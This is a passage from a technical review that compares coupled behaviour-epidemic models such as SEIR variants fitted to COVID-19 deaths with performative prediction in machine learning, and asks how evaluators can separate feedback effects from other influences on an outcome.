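# Evaluating AI systems that change the behaviour they predict: what coupled models of behaviour and epidemics offer

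## How behaviour and disease shape each other, and how predictions do the same

People change their behaviour during an epidemic, which in turn changes how the disease spreads. When deaths rise, people stay at home, wear masks and see fewer friends. Infections then fall, and many people go back to their old habits, which lets infections rise again. Epidemiologists build mathematical models of this loop, and COVID-19 gave them the motive and the data to build hundreds.

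Predictions can set off the same kind of loop. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a navigation system that predicts that a country road will be the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams, and the prediction turns out wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an opposite example in their survey *Performative Prediction*, where a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Published epidemic forecasts can also set off such a loop if their readers act on them.

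In both fields, an evaluator sees only outcomes that people's responses have already altered. A low death count may mean a mild pathogen or a cautious public. A high click rate may mean that the platform predicted its visitors' tastes well, or that visitors click on whatever is at the top of the page. The *feedback effect* is the part of a measured outcome that exists because people responded to the disease or to the system's output. It can raise or lower the outcome. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) gives an example of each from COVID-19. In the first wave, voluntary mask-wearing and hygiene helped to lower and delay the peak, while in 2021 some vaccinated people returned to their pre-pandemic level of contact and cancelled part of the vaccine's benefit. The response also changes over time. Urmi and Pant and their colleagues found that people's avoidance of contact declined steadily over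 the pandemic but rose again during periods of intense mortality.

Epidemiologists use *coupled models*, in which behaviour and disease change each other over time, to separate the feedback effect from the rest of an outcome. Most of these start from an older model that leaves behaviour out.

### The SEIR model

The SEIR model sorts a population of N people into four states: susceptible (S), exposed (E, meaning infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I) and recovered (R). People pass through the states in that order. In the notation of Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, four equations set the pace:

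```
dS/dt = −βSI/N
dE/dt = βSI/N − κE
dI/dt = κE − γI
dR/dt = γI
```

Here β is the transmission rate, roughly the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everyone they met were susceptible. The fraction S/N reduces that number as fewer people remain susceptible. On average, an exposed person becomes infectious after 1/κ days, and an infectious person recovers after 1/γ days.

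The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, define it as the expected number of infections that one person causes over the whole infectious period in a population of susceptible people. The definition assumes that nobody in that population has changed their behaviour yet.

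If the transmission rate β is 0.25 a day and the recovery rate γ is 0.10 a day, an infectious person stays infectious for ten days and infects 0.25 others a day, on average, so R0 is 2.5. If people halve their contacts, β drops to 0.125 a day and each case leads to 1.25 others. An analyst who estimates the reproduction number from case counts will then get 1.25, even though the pathogen has not changed.

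In an SEIR model, infections stop growing once the susceptible share of the population falls below one divided by the reproduction number. Someone who mistakes a reproduction number of 1.25 for a property of the pathogen will expect growth to end after a fifth of the population has caught the disease. If people then resume their normal contacts, growth continues until three fifths have. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the bias from leaving out behaviour in this way in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*. The opposite mistake is to attribute a fall in the fitted β entirely to behaviour. Proverbio and colleagues point out that a single transmission rate combines the effects of behavioural feedback, new variants and government measures.

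### Putting behaviour into the model

A simple way to add behaviour is to let transmission fall as deaths rise. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* divides the transmission term by 1 + (δ/δc)^k. Here δ is the current death rate, δc is the death rate at which transmission halves, and k is how sharply people react. If δc is very large, nobody reacts and the model becomes the ordinary SEIR model.

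If k is 1 in the example above, each case infects 2.5 people when there are no deaths, 1.25 when deaths reach δc, and exactly 1 when they reach one and a half times δc. At that point infections stop growing, even though almost everybody is still susceptible. If deaths climb higher, the epidemic shrinks, people relax and growth resumes. Deaths therefore tend to hover around a level that depends on how much death the public will tolerate before it acts, either as a plateau or in waves, whereas an ordinary SEIR model would produce one tall peak. Whether deaths plateau or come in waves depends a good deal on delay. When LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2024) simulated several formulas of this kind in *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models*, more stages of delay between infections and public awareness of them produced bigger waves.

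R0 stays at 2.5 throughout because it describes the moment before anybody reacts. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) shows how much R0 can leave out. In its model of a disease that never dies out, awareness lowers the long-run share of infected people by 73% compared with the corresponding model without awareness, although R0 is the same in both. Susceptible people who withdraw from contact account for 79% of the reduction, and infectious people who keep apart account for the other 21%. These numbers come from assumed parameter values, not from data on a real population. But the comparison has the right form for a feedback effect, because it compares the outcome with the response to the outcome without it and keeps everything else equal.

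Behaviour in models like these is *endogenous*, meaning that the model generates it from its own current state, such as recent deaths. Behaviour is *exogenous* when the modeller supplies it from outside, for example as lockdown dates or mobility data. Both terms describe how the model handles behaviour, not why people behave as they do. People may well have stayed home because of the death count, but a model that takes their recorded movements as an input still treats their behaviour as exogenous.

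LeJeune and colleagues examined more than 40 compartmental models from 37 papers and found a trade-off between exogenous and endogenous models. Exogenous models can fit past data closely. A model of COVID-19 in Canada, for instance, could reproduce several waves by using a separate transmission rate for each period of government policy, but to forecast with it, the modellers had to assume future policies and contacts. Endogenous models generate waves by themselves, and LeJeune and colleagues, one of whom builds such models, favour them. For an evaluator, the more serious limitation of an exogenous model is that it can't show how people would have behaved if the virus had been deadlier or there had been no vaccine. It simulates the new epidemic with the old behaviour, because nothing in the model connects the two.

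Endogenous models also differ over why people change what they do. In the simplest, people respond to *prevalence*, the share of the population currently infected, or to deaths, as in the formula above. Other models treat *fear* as something that spreads. LeJeune and colleagues describe one in which susceptible people become fearful at a rate that rises with the number in quarantine; fearful people catch the disease less readily, and they calm down faster when more of the population is healthy. A third family has people weigh *payoffs*. If X is the share of people who take precautions, then

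dX/dt = X(1 − X)(mF − c),

where F is the number of cases people believe there are, m is the weight they give to the risk and c is the cost of taking care. Precautions spread while mF exceeds c and fade when it does not. The factor X(1 − X) makes change slow when nearly everyone already acts alike. It comes from models of *imitation*, in which people copy others who seem to be doing better, and which can produce cycles without any help from policy: once most people take precautions the risk is low, so dropping them looks attractive, and others follow.

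*Behavioral change models for infectious disease transmission* (Jo, Sharbayta and Buonomo, 2026) reviewed 216 studies from 2020 to 2025 and assigned each a main mechanism. Response to prevalence was the most common, at 47%, followed by media coverage and awareness at 25% and policy triggers such as lockdowns at 19%. Game theory, which covers payoff-based choice, and social learning, which covers imitation, each accounted for 5% or less. Behaviour acted on the contact or transmission rate in 91% of the studies, and 73% concerned COVID-19.

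Jo and colleagues count the media and policy models together as exogenous, which gives 44%. That is probably too high by the definition used here, because some of the media models contain a stock of news coverage that grows with infections, and some of the policy models impose a lockdown when infections cross a threshold. In both cases the model generates the behaviour from its own state.

Prevalence-driven models are popular largely because they need few extra parameters and no data on behaviour. They may be good enough for a short forecast, but it would be rash to read them as findings about psychology. The same caution applies to models of awareness or fear, which usually assume that behaviour changes in proportion to either. Proverbio and colleagues checked that assumption against survey data from Italian regions during COVID-19 and found that awareness, beliefs and trust explained people's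 behaviour poorly.

### Predictions that change their own target

Standard machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. A developer trains a model on one sample and tests it on another from the same source, and the model's predictions affect neither sample. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and founded the field of the same name. *Performative prediction* is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. That prediction is *self-fulfilling*, whereas the navigation system's prediction about the country road was *self-defeating*.

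Their central device is the *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) for the data that the population produces once somebody deploys the model with those parameters. *Performative risk* is the model's expected loss, its average penalty for error, on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Most of the difficulty arises because the parameters θ affect both the predictions and the source of the data.

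An example adapted from the paper's biased coin shows how this affects evaluation. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and when a model predicts a 50% chance of some outcome for everybody, it happens to 56% of the first group and 44% of the second. Suppose also that for every point by which a prediction departs from 50%, the true chance moves 0.4 of a point in the same direction. If the developer deploys a model that predicts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, the first group's rate becomes 56 + 4 = 60% and the second's becomes 44 − 4 = 40%, so the predictions are exactly right. Retraining on the new data produces the same model, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call *performative stability*. Yet the predictions created 8 of the 20 points that now separate the groups, and no check of accuracy on data from the deployed model will reveal this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner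 compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against the model.

A prediction can influence an outcome and still be accurate, as economists worked out in the 1950s. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, argued that if the outcome responds to a public prediction without sudden jumps, at least one prediction will come true after it is published. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a modern version of this result: accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) states that "accuracy can be a paradoxical notion" where predictions determine interventions. For example, a school district that predicts which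 pupils will drop out, in order to help them, wants those predictions to turn out wrong.

Performative risk can also mislead an evaluator. If a model that predicts 80% and 20% is deployed in the same population, the true rates move to 68% and 32%, so the model is wrong by 12 points in each group. Its average squared error is still lower than the accurate model's (0.232 against 0.240), because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting the population as it is, from *steering*, moving the population to where the loss is smaller. The exaggerating model achieves its lower error through steering. On data from before its deployment, its error would have been 0.28, so it would have looked worse than the accurate model.

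In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining swings between 0 and 1 and never settles. Their main theorem is that retraining converges to a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. The theorem also assumes that D(θ) has no memory, meaning that the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Epidemics routinely violate this assumption, since people who have lived through two waves respond differently to the third. Kehrenberg and colleagues cover extensions in which the population carries a state from one deployment to the next, which are closer to what epidemiologists mean by a coupled model.

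### The quantity an evaluator wants

An evaluator wants the difference between the outcome under the deployed system and the outcome under a stated alternative. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention, like giving a drug, and the effect of either is undefined until the alternative is specified. In the two-group example, the deployed model widens the gap by 8 points compared with predicting 50% for everybody, but narrows it by 16 points compared with the exaggerating model.

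A prediction alone affects outcomes only through the people who act on it, so its entire effect is a feedback effect. An AI system that also does part of the work has a direct effect too. To isolate its feedback effect, the evaluator needs an alternative in which the system does the same work but people do not change their behaviour in response. In both cases, the evaluator cannot observe the alternative for the same people at the same time. A comparison group can stand in for it if there is no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate the missing outcome from a model, and it matters whether the data can support the estimate.

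### Identifiability and the recovery test

A parameter is *identifiable* if the available data can determine its value. A transmission rate of 0.25 with contacts halved gives an effective rate of 0.125, and so does a rate of 0.5 with contacts cut by three quarters. Early case counts depend only on the effective rate, so neither the transmission rate nor the reduction in contacts is identifiable from them, however many there are. Karami and colleagues call this a lack of *structural* identifiability, meaning that even perfect data would not determine the value. A parameter is *practically* identifiable if the short, noisy series actually available can determine it.

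In *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) ran into the practical problem with 27 weeks of confirmed cases from New York City. They used models without an exposed state, drew 500,000 random sets of parameter values for each, and kept the 2,500 whose epidemics came closest to the recorded one. Adding a behavioural response cut the error of the average fitted curve by 23.4%, but it did not pin down the response, since the plausible ranges for the behavioural parameters were hardly narrower after fitting than before. In the sets they kept, high transmission tended to go with a public that reacts at low prevalence, because a more contagious virus among cautious people produced much the same case counts as a less contagious one among people who were slower to react.

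Good fit, then, is weak evidence about behaviour. A *recovery test* is a more direct check. Researchers generate artificial data from chosen parameter values, run the estimation method on those data, and see whether it finds the values again. The test exposes weaknesses in the estimates and shows, before anyone pays to collect more data, how much those data would help. Karami and colleagues run it on 500 noisy copies of each artificial epidemic. In their SEIR experiments, adding counts of infectious and recovered people to the counts of new cases greatly improved the estimates of how fast people become infectious and recover.

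In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could recover known payoffs from simulated infections in a model of payoff-based choice. The model has four payoff gaps, which measure how much better or worse off people are for complying with social distancing, depending on how many others comply and how widespread the disease is. They simulated six scenarios, 200 times each, and estimated the gaps from 60 days of infections. The model fitted all six about equally well, with the typical misfit varying by about 5% between the best and the worst. In four scenarios the estimated payoffs were close to the truth, with total errors between 0.01 and 0.11. In the other two the errors were 3.0 and 3.6, on payoffs whose true sizes add up to 4.6 and 4.2. Both of these were epidemics with a single large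 peak, in which the incentives never sustained compliance. The estimates probably failed because incentives have little effect on the infection curve when few people act on them.

In the two scenarios where the payoffs were badly wrong, the forecasts still tracked infections closely. In two of the scenarios where the payoffs were nearly right, the median forecast could miss the peaks, because the true values lay near a boundary between kinds of epidemic and a small error was enough to cross it. Forecast accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a method has the right account of behaviour. For an evaluator who wants to know what would have happened under an alternative, a wrong account that forecasts well is a greater danger than a nearly right one that forecasts badly, because the incentives may start to matter under that alternative.

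A recovery test is also easier than estimation from real data, because the model's own equations generate the artificial data, so the simulated people behave exactly as the model assumes. A method that fails the test is unlikely to do better on real data, but one that passes may still give precise estimates for a mechanism that was absent from the real epidemic.

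## The first COVID-19 wave fitted with and without behaviour

Hong and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies that modelled interventions against COVID-19. Only 38% of the studies tried to include human behaviour, often through a single factor such as mobility. Pant and colleagues measured how leaving behaviour out changes the estimates by fitting four models to the same death data. The transmission rate stays constant in one model and falls as deaths rise in the other three.

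### Four models of the same deaths

All four are SEIR models with a fifth state for people who have died. Infectious people recover at rate γ and die at a much lower rate, written μ here, so a population with I infectious people has M = μI deaths a day. The models differ only in the transmission rate:

```
constant:     β(t) = β0
exponential:  β(t) = β0 · exp(−ζM)
rational:     β(t) = β0 / (1 + ζM)
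mixed:        β(t) = β0 · exp(−ζM) / (1 + ζM)
```

The parameter ζ (zeta) measures how strongly people react. If ζ is 0.01 and 50 people die in a day, transmission drops to 61% of its starting value in the exponential form, 67% in the rational form and 40% in the mixed form. The rational form is the awareness formula described earlier with k set to 1, and in this form transmission halves when deaths reach 1/ζ a day. Setting ζ to zero turns any of the three into the constant model. R0 is β0/(γ + μ) in all four models.

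The data are daily deaths from 1 March to 1 July 2020, smoothed with a seven-day average, for 19 US states and the District of Columbia. This was before vaccines and the major variants, so transmission changed mainly because people changed their behaviour, either voluntarily or because governments required it. Pant and colleagues assumed that people become infectious three days after infection and remain infectious for ten days. For each location, they estimated R0, the share of people infectious at the start, the death rate μ and, in the behavioural models, ζ.

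Their method was *approximate Bayesian computation*, which uses simulations instead of a formula for the probability of the data. Barboza and colleagues used the simplest version for New York City, drawing parameter values at random and keeping those whose simulated epidemics were close enough to the recorded one. Pant and colleagues used a sequential version with up to ten rounds and allowed R0 to range from 1.2 to 6. Each round keeps 1,000 sets of parameter values, and the next round draws new sets near those and requires a closer fit. They measured distance as the sum of the squared errors in predicted daily deaths divided by the sum of the squared recorded daily deaths. A perfect fit scores 0, and a model that predicts no deaths scores 1.

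To compare two models, the algorithm draws a model as well as parameter values, with each model equally likely at the start. If 95% of the draws it keeps are of the behavioural model, the odds in that model's favour are 19 to 1, and these odds are the *Bayes factor*.

### A less contagious virus that infects more people

The mixed form did better than the constant model in 18 of the 20 locations, on both median error and the Bayes factor. In Ohio, the median error fell from 0.069 to 0.006. The Bayes factors in those 18 locations ranged from 3.7 in New Jersey to more than 11,000 in the District of Columbia. In many of them, deaths rose steeply and then declined slowly, a shape the constant model cannot reproduce because its curve falls too fast. The exponential and rational forms did about as well overall as the mixed form. The Bayes factor favoured the constant model in Iowa, by about 2 to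 1, and in New York, by about 50 to 1.

The better fit is not very surprising, because each behavioural model contains the constant model as a special case and has one more parameter. Other kinds of flexibility can also improve the fit. When Barboza and colleagues restarted a model without behaviour at the start of each wave in New York City, its error fell by 48.6%, about twice the further reduction from adding behaviour.

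In all 20 locations, the constant model gave a lower R0 than the mixed form and a larger *final size*, the share of the population that has caught the disease by the time the epidemic ends. The median gap in R0 was 1.26, with a range from 0.15 to 2.67. The median gap in final size was 2.96 percentage points, and the largest was 7.87 points, in Wisconsin. Both errors follow from leaving out behaviour, although Pant and colleagues call the combination of a less contagious virus and more infections a paradox.

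A constant model underestimates R0 because it uses a single transmission rate for the whole period, including the weeks when people were staying at home. A rate high enough to match the steep rise in March would make deaths collapse soon after the peak, whereas the recorded deaths tailed off slowly. A lower rate matches the tail better but the rise worse. The best fit is a compromise, below the rate that applied before anyone reacted. A behavioural model can avoid this compromise by starting with a high rate and letting it drop.

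The final size depends on whether infections start to fall because people have become more careful or because too few of them are still susceptible. In a constant model nobody becomes more careful, so a large part of the population has to catch the disease before deaths can peak. The recorded deaths do not rule this out, because the death rate μ is free to vary, and a lower μ gives the same number of deaths from more infections.

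An epidemic also overshoots, because many people are still infectious when infections begin to fall, and they go on infecting others. With a constant R0 of 2, infections start to fall when half the population has caught the disease, but 80% catch it in the end. If people are cautious around the peak, fewer are infectious at that point and the overshoot is smaller.

An invented example using the median gaps shows how the two errors are related. Suppose the constant model gives an R0 of 2, and so a final size of 80%, while the behavioural model gives an R0 of 3.26 and a final size of 77%. With an R0 of 3.26 and no behavioural response, 96% of the population would catch the disease. The feedback effect is the difference between 96% and 77%, or 19 points, because that comparison changes the response and keeps the virus the same. The three-point gap between the two fitted models is an estimation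 error, because the models differ in how contagious and deadly they take the virus to be, as well as in how they treat behaviour. An analyst who mistook those three points for the feedback effect would conclude that behaviour had hardly mattered.

### The final-size theorem

Pant and colleagues also proved that if a behavioural model and a constant model have the same R0, the behavioural model's final size is never larger than the constant model's.

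The proof is short. Let *a* be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. At any moment a susceptible person's risk of infection is β(t)I/N, and adding this up over the whole epidemic gives −ln(1 − a), where 1 − a is the share that escapes. Since β(t) never exceeds β0, the sum can't exceed R0·a. Therefore

ln(1 − a) + R0·a ≥ 0,

and the two sides are equal when transmission is constant. As *a* increases from zero, the left-hand side rises from zero, turns, and comes back to zero at the constant model's final size. Beyond that point it is negative, so no behavioural model with the same R0 can end up there.

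The theorem assumes that almost everyone is susceptible at the start, that people mix evenly, that those who recover stay immune, and that the total population, counting the dead, stays fixed. It also assumes that people's responses only lower transmission below β0, so it does not cover a population that takes more risks than it did before the epidemic. The result covers all three forms of the response because its exact shape makes no difference.

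The theorem does not prove what the fits showed in the 20 locations, because it assumes that the models have the same R0, and the fitted models do not. In the invented example, it guarantees only that an epidemic with an R0 of 3.26 reaches at most 96% of the population. That limit is well above the constant model's 80%, so the theorem does not rule out a larger epidemic than the constant model predicts. Pant and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the double bias "an inevitable mathematical consequence" of ignoring feedback.

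A recovery test provides better support. The behavioural models generated artificial death data, using parameter values fitted to Massachusetts and several strengths of response. A little noise was added, and both kinds of model were fitted to the result. The behavioural models recovered the true R0 and final size. The constant model underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the response got stronger.

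Other studies have found the R0 error with different models. In *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015), a model with fixed contacts gave an R0 of 1.03 for simulated data with a true R0 of 1.2. The error was more extreme in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025), where the simulated epidemics had a brief rise in cases and a long decline. The models without behaviour averaged over the two phases and gave an R0 close to 1. Outbreaks simulated with those fitted models died out after fewer than ten infections on average.

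### How much the real data support

It seems well established that leaving out behaviour biases estimates of R0 downwards, at least when the data run past the peak. The sizes of the two gaps and the claim about final size are much less certain.

The 20 locations were selected from 51. Pant and colleagues dropped places with too few deaths, places where deaths peaked in the last three weeks of the period, and places where average deaths in the final fortnight were still above 40% of the peak. They also dropped Colorado because of a jump in its reporting. The final list excludes Texas, California and Florida. Such rules are reasonable, since a model of a single wave needs a complete wave to fit. But the 40% rule removes places where deaths levelled off after the peak, which tends to happen when people respond strongly to deaths. The rule may well have removed some of the clearest cases of feedback.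 Pant and colleagues did fit all 51 locations as a check, but they advise caution about the estimates from the 31 they had excluded.

The paper describes its criteria as pre-specified, although the sample shrank between versions. The preprint that Pant and colleagues posted in December 2025 covered 30 locations. The result held in that larger sample too, with the behavioural models performing better in at least 28 locations and the constant model giving the lower R0 in all 30.

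New York had one of the country's earliest and worst outbreaks, strict public health measures and well-documented changes in behaviour, yet the comparison favoured the model in which people don't change their behaviour. Pant and colleagues point out that New York's deaths fell about as fast as they had risen. A fast fall can mean that people hardly reacted, or that they reacted so quickly that transmission stopped, and their models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

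The range of values allowed for ζ, which was 0 to 0.05 everywhere, may have contributed. ζ multiplies the absolute number of daily deaths, not deaths per head. At 500 deaths a day, which New York exceeded, a ζ of 0.0014 halves transmission even in the exponential form. About 97% of the allowed range implies a stronger response than that, mostly an implausibly strong one, and draws from that part of the range lower the Bayes factor for the behavioural model. Either way, data from a population that changed its behaviour greatly can favour a model without behaviour.

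The final sizes look implausible. In all three behavioural forms, people respond only to today's deaths. As deaths approach zero, they go back to their old contacts and transmission returns to β0, so the epidemic can't end until the susceptible share has fallen below 1/R0, which sets a minimum for the behavioural model's final size. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) finds the same limit, for the same reason, in a model where people would rather not distance. When the two R0 estimates differ by the median gap of 1.26, the constant model can have the larger final size only if both final sizes are at least about 65% of the population.

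For comparison, *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* used deaths and mobility data to estimate that 3.7% of Americans had caught the virus by 1 June 2020, with wide variation between states. The final size also includes later infections, but most infections in the constant model must come before July, because deaths in that model can fall only as susceptible people run out.

The behavioural models share this problem to some degree. When caution depends only on current deaths, deaths tend to stay level, so a lasting decline requires the pool of susceptible people to shrink. In real populations, deaths could also keep falling because people could stay careful, and governments could keep restrictions in place, after deaths had fallen. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave out delays and any memory of past deaths. The 2.96-point gap is therefore between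 two models whose results are probably both far too high, and it gives little indication of how far either is from the truth.

Final size is also an odd target because an epidemic can take too long to reach it. In *Mathematical analysis of simple behavioral epidemic models*, LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2024) simulated a model with a strong response to perceived infections and permanent immunity, and the disease took nearly 400,000 days to die out. The final size of an epidemic that long has no bearing on any of a health department's decisions.

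The R0 estimates also depend on the assumed three days between infection and infectiousness, which is shorter than some published figures. If deaths double every week and people stay infectious for ten days, R0 is about 2.6 with a three-day delay and about 3.0 with a five-day delay. All four models share the three-day assumption, so changing it is unlikely to reverse the sign of the gap, but Pant and colleagues did not test how much the size of the gap would change. The three behavioural forms gave similar values of R0, but this is only mildly reassuring because all three assume an immediate response to local deaths.

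### How long before the response shows in the data

In reality the response takes time. News of deaths has to reach people, and people have to act on it. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, examined how such a delay affects estimation. They used the SEIRb model (the b stands for behaviour), which Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, had built to predict US deaths months ahead. It adds two equations to the SEIR model. In slightly simplified form they are

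```
β(t) = β0 · w / (1 + αF)^q
dF/dt = (f − F) / λ
```

Here f is the current death rate per head and F is the death rate people perceive, which follows f with an average delay of λ days. The parameter α measures how sensitive people are to perceived deaths, q sets how steeply transmission falls as perceived deaths rise, and w is a weather factor. In the original version, people become alarmed and calm down at different speeds, so λ has one value when deaths are rising and another when they are falling.

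Osi and Ghaffarzadegan tested whether this model's parameters could be recovered from data. They chose realistic values for COVID-19 and simulated 100 epidemics, each with its own random disturbances representing things like holidays and weather. They then tried to recover the transmission rate β0, the sensitivity α and the delay λ from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths, by minimising the squared differences between the model's deaths and those in the simulated epidemic. They did this once with deaths alone and once with deaths plus the population's contact rate, a perfect record of its behaviour. In a third version they fitted an ordinary SEIR model, which leaves out behaviour and has only β0 to estimate.

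With SEIRb, the model that had generated the data, the estimate of β0 was close to the true value at every stage. But estimates of the behavioural parameters, sensitivity and delay, were biased and widely scattered when based on 60 days of deaths, and became reasonable only after the first wave had passed. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan fitted the correct equations to an exact record of deaths, so neither bad data nor a bad model can explain the poor early estimates. Their explanation is that deaths recorded before people have reacted contain almost no information about how people react.

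The second equation shows part of the reason. While deaths grow at a steady rate g, F = f/(1 + gλ), so perceived deaths are a constant fraction of actual deaths. The transmission rate then depends on sensitivity and delay only through the ratio α/(1 + gλ). If deaths double every week, g is about 0.1 a day. People with a 20-day delay then perceive a third of the current death rate, and people with a 50-day delay perceive a sixth. A public with the 50-day delay therefore produces the same curve as one with the 20-day delay if it is twice as sensitive. The two curves separate when growth slows and deaths begin to fall, because the public with the longer delay stays cautious for longer.

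This limit is practical rather than structural. LeJeune and colleagues showed, for a version of SEIRb in which people respond to infections, that a perfect record of infections determines both the sensitivity and the delay when q is a whole number from 1 to 5. Both could be determined from tiny departures from steady growth in perfect data, but noise hides these departures in the early data of a real epidemic.

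Osi and Ghaffarzadegan then used each set of estimates to project deaths over the following 365 days. The table gives the change in projection error relative to SEIRb fitted to 60 days of deaths.

| Data used for fitting | SEIRb, deaths only | SEIRb, deaths and contact rate | SEIR, deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | reference | −8% | −11% |
| First 120 days | −36% | −79% | +93% |
| First 365 days | −82% | −82% | −36% |

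At 60 days, the model without behaviour beat the true model, even when the true model had the extra data, and it also estimated β0 more accurately. With so little data, one parameter is easier to estimate than three, and a model without behaviour is nearly right as long as behaviour has barely changed. At 120 days, the error of the model without behaviour was three times that of the true model fitted to the same deaths. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan worry that such early success makes modellers overconfident, and that they keep using a behaviour-free model long after it has stopped working.

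Their result also narrows what Pant and colleagues found. Leaving out behaviour has little effect on an estimate of R0 that uses only the first weeks, before people have reacted. The bias appears when the data run through the peak and the decline, as the 123 days of US deaths did. In the simulations, more data of that kind made the problem worse, and with 365 days the estimates of β0 from the model without behaviour clustered tightly around a wrong value. The narrow uncertainty range did not reveal the error because it was calculated on the assumption that the model was correct.

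The contact data helped most at 120 days, when they removed about two thirds of the error that remained with deaths alone. At 60 days they made little difference to the projections, presumably because people had not yet responded much. They did improve the 60-day estimates of sensitivity and delay, but these were still far from the true values. By 365 days the deaths alone contained enough information, and the contact data added nothing. Smaller samples of contact data from the first wave still helped considerably, so a cheaper survey could be useful.

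Comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Each projection covers the 365 days after its data end, so the rows cover different periods of the epidemic, some of which may be easier to predict.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan varied the delay in the public's response from 20 to 200 days and found that one full wave of data was necessary and roughly sufficient at every delay, because a slower response makes the first wave longer. The amount of data needed therefore depends on whether the population has been through a cycle of alarm and relaxation, and a fixed number of days is a poor guide to that. The main results also held when they added seasons, fading immunity and new variants to the simulated epidemics, all of which can produce waves of their own.

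One wave is nonetheless a minimum, because the test was easier than a real epidemic. The equations were known to be right, the death counts had no errors, and the contact rate was exactly the quantity that drives transmission, whereas phone data record movement. Most of the disease parameters were known too. When Osi and Ghaffarzadegan hid more of them, even the early estimates of the disease parameters became unreliable. Behavioural parameters are also harder to get from other studies. Laboratory studies can help establish an incubation period, which will be much the same in Texas and Italy, but there is no such source for a population's sensitivity to deaths, which varies from place to place.

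Real data can fall far short of the test, as the New York City data that Barboza and colleagues used show. They span three waves but left the behavioural parameters almost undetermined, partly because they count only confirmed cases. If more people got tested in the autumn than in the summer, recorded cases would have risen without any change in transmission or behaviour, and the fitted parameters would have shifted to account for the rise.

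## Rival behaviour models that fit the same epidemic

The three formulas for behaviour that Pant and colleagues fitted were closely related. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) compared three models that differ much more. They fitted each one to weekly deaths from the first COVID-19 wave in eight cities (Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro and Santiago de Chile) and the South African province of Gauteng.

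### Three accounts of caution

All three are SEIR models with ten age groups and a delay between infection and reported death. They differ in what lowers the *force of infection* (λ), the rate at which a susceptible person catches the disease.

The mobility model takes behaviour from Google's published reports on people's movements. If m is the average percentage change in visits to every kind of place except parks, the model multiplies λ by

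(1 − |m|/100)².

The square appears because a meeting takes two people. If everyone goes out 40% less, meetings fall to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of their old number. Behaviour is exogenous in this model.

The cautious-group model divides susceptible people into ordinary and cautious ones. Cautious people catch the disease at the lower rate rλ, where r is less than 1. People move between the groups at these rates:

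```
ordinary → cautious:   a · (1 − exp(−gD))
cautious → ordinary:   b · (S + R) / N
```

Here D is the number of deaths reported the day before, and S and R are the numbers of ordinary susceptible people and recovered people. The parameter a is the fastest rate at which people can turn cautious, g measures how easily deaths alarm them, and b is their tendency to relax. Caution therefore takes time to build up, and it fades faster when ordinary susceptible and recovered people make up more of the population.

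The death-response model has no groups. It multiplies everybody's λ by

1 / (1 + ξD + ψC),

where C is the total number of deaths reported so far. Without the last term, this is the rational form that Pant and colleagues used. The last term gives the public a permanent memory, because C never falls. If ξ is 0.01 and ψ is 0.0005, then 50 deaths in a day after a total of 2,000 cut transmission to 40% of its starting value, and when the deaths stop it recovers only to 50%. Deaths can then keep falling while most people are still susceptible, which they could not do in the models of Pant and colleagues.

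None of the three models separates voluntary caution from obedience to government orders.

### Which model fits best depends on the measure

Gozzi and colleagues fitted the models with the same sequential method as Pant and colleagues. The fitting error in the table is how far the median curve was from the data on average, as a share of average weekly deaths. The last column shows which model had the lowest median error in a separate forecasting test.

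| Place | Fitting error: mobility | Fitting error: cautious group | Fitting error: death response | Favoured by BIC (weight) | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | cautious group (99.99%) | cautious group |
| Chicago | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | cautious group (99.90%) | mobility |
| Gauteng | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.34 | mobility (94.20%) | cautious group |
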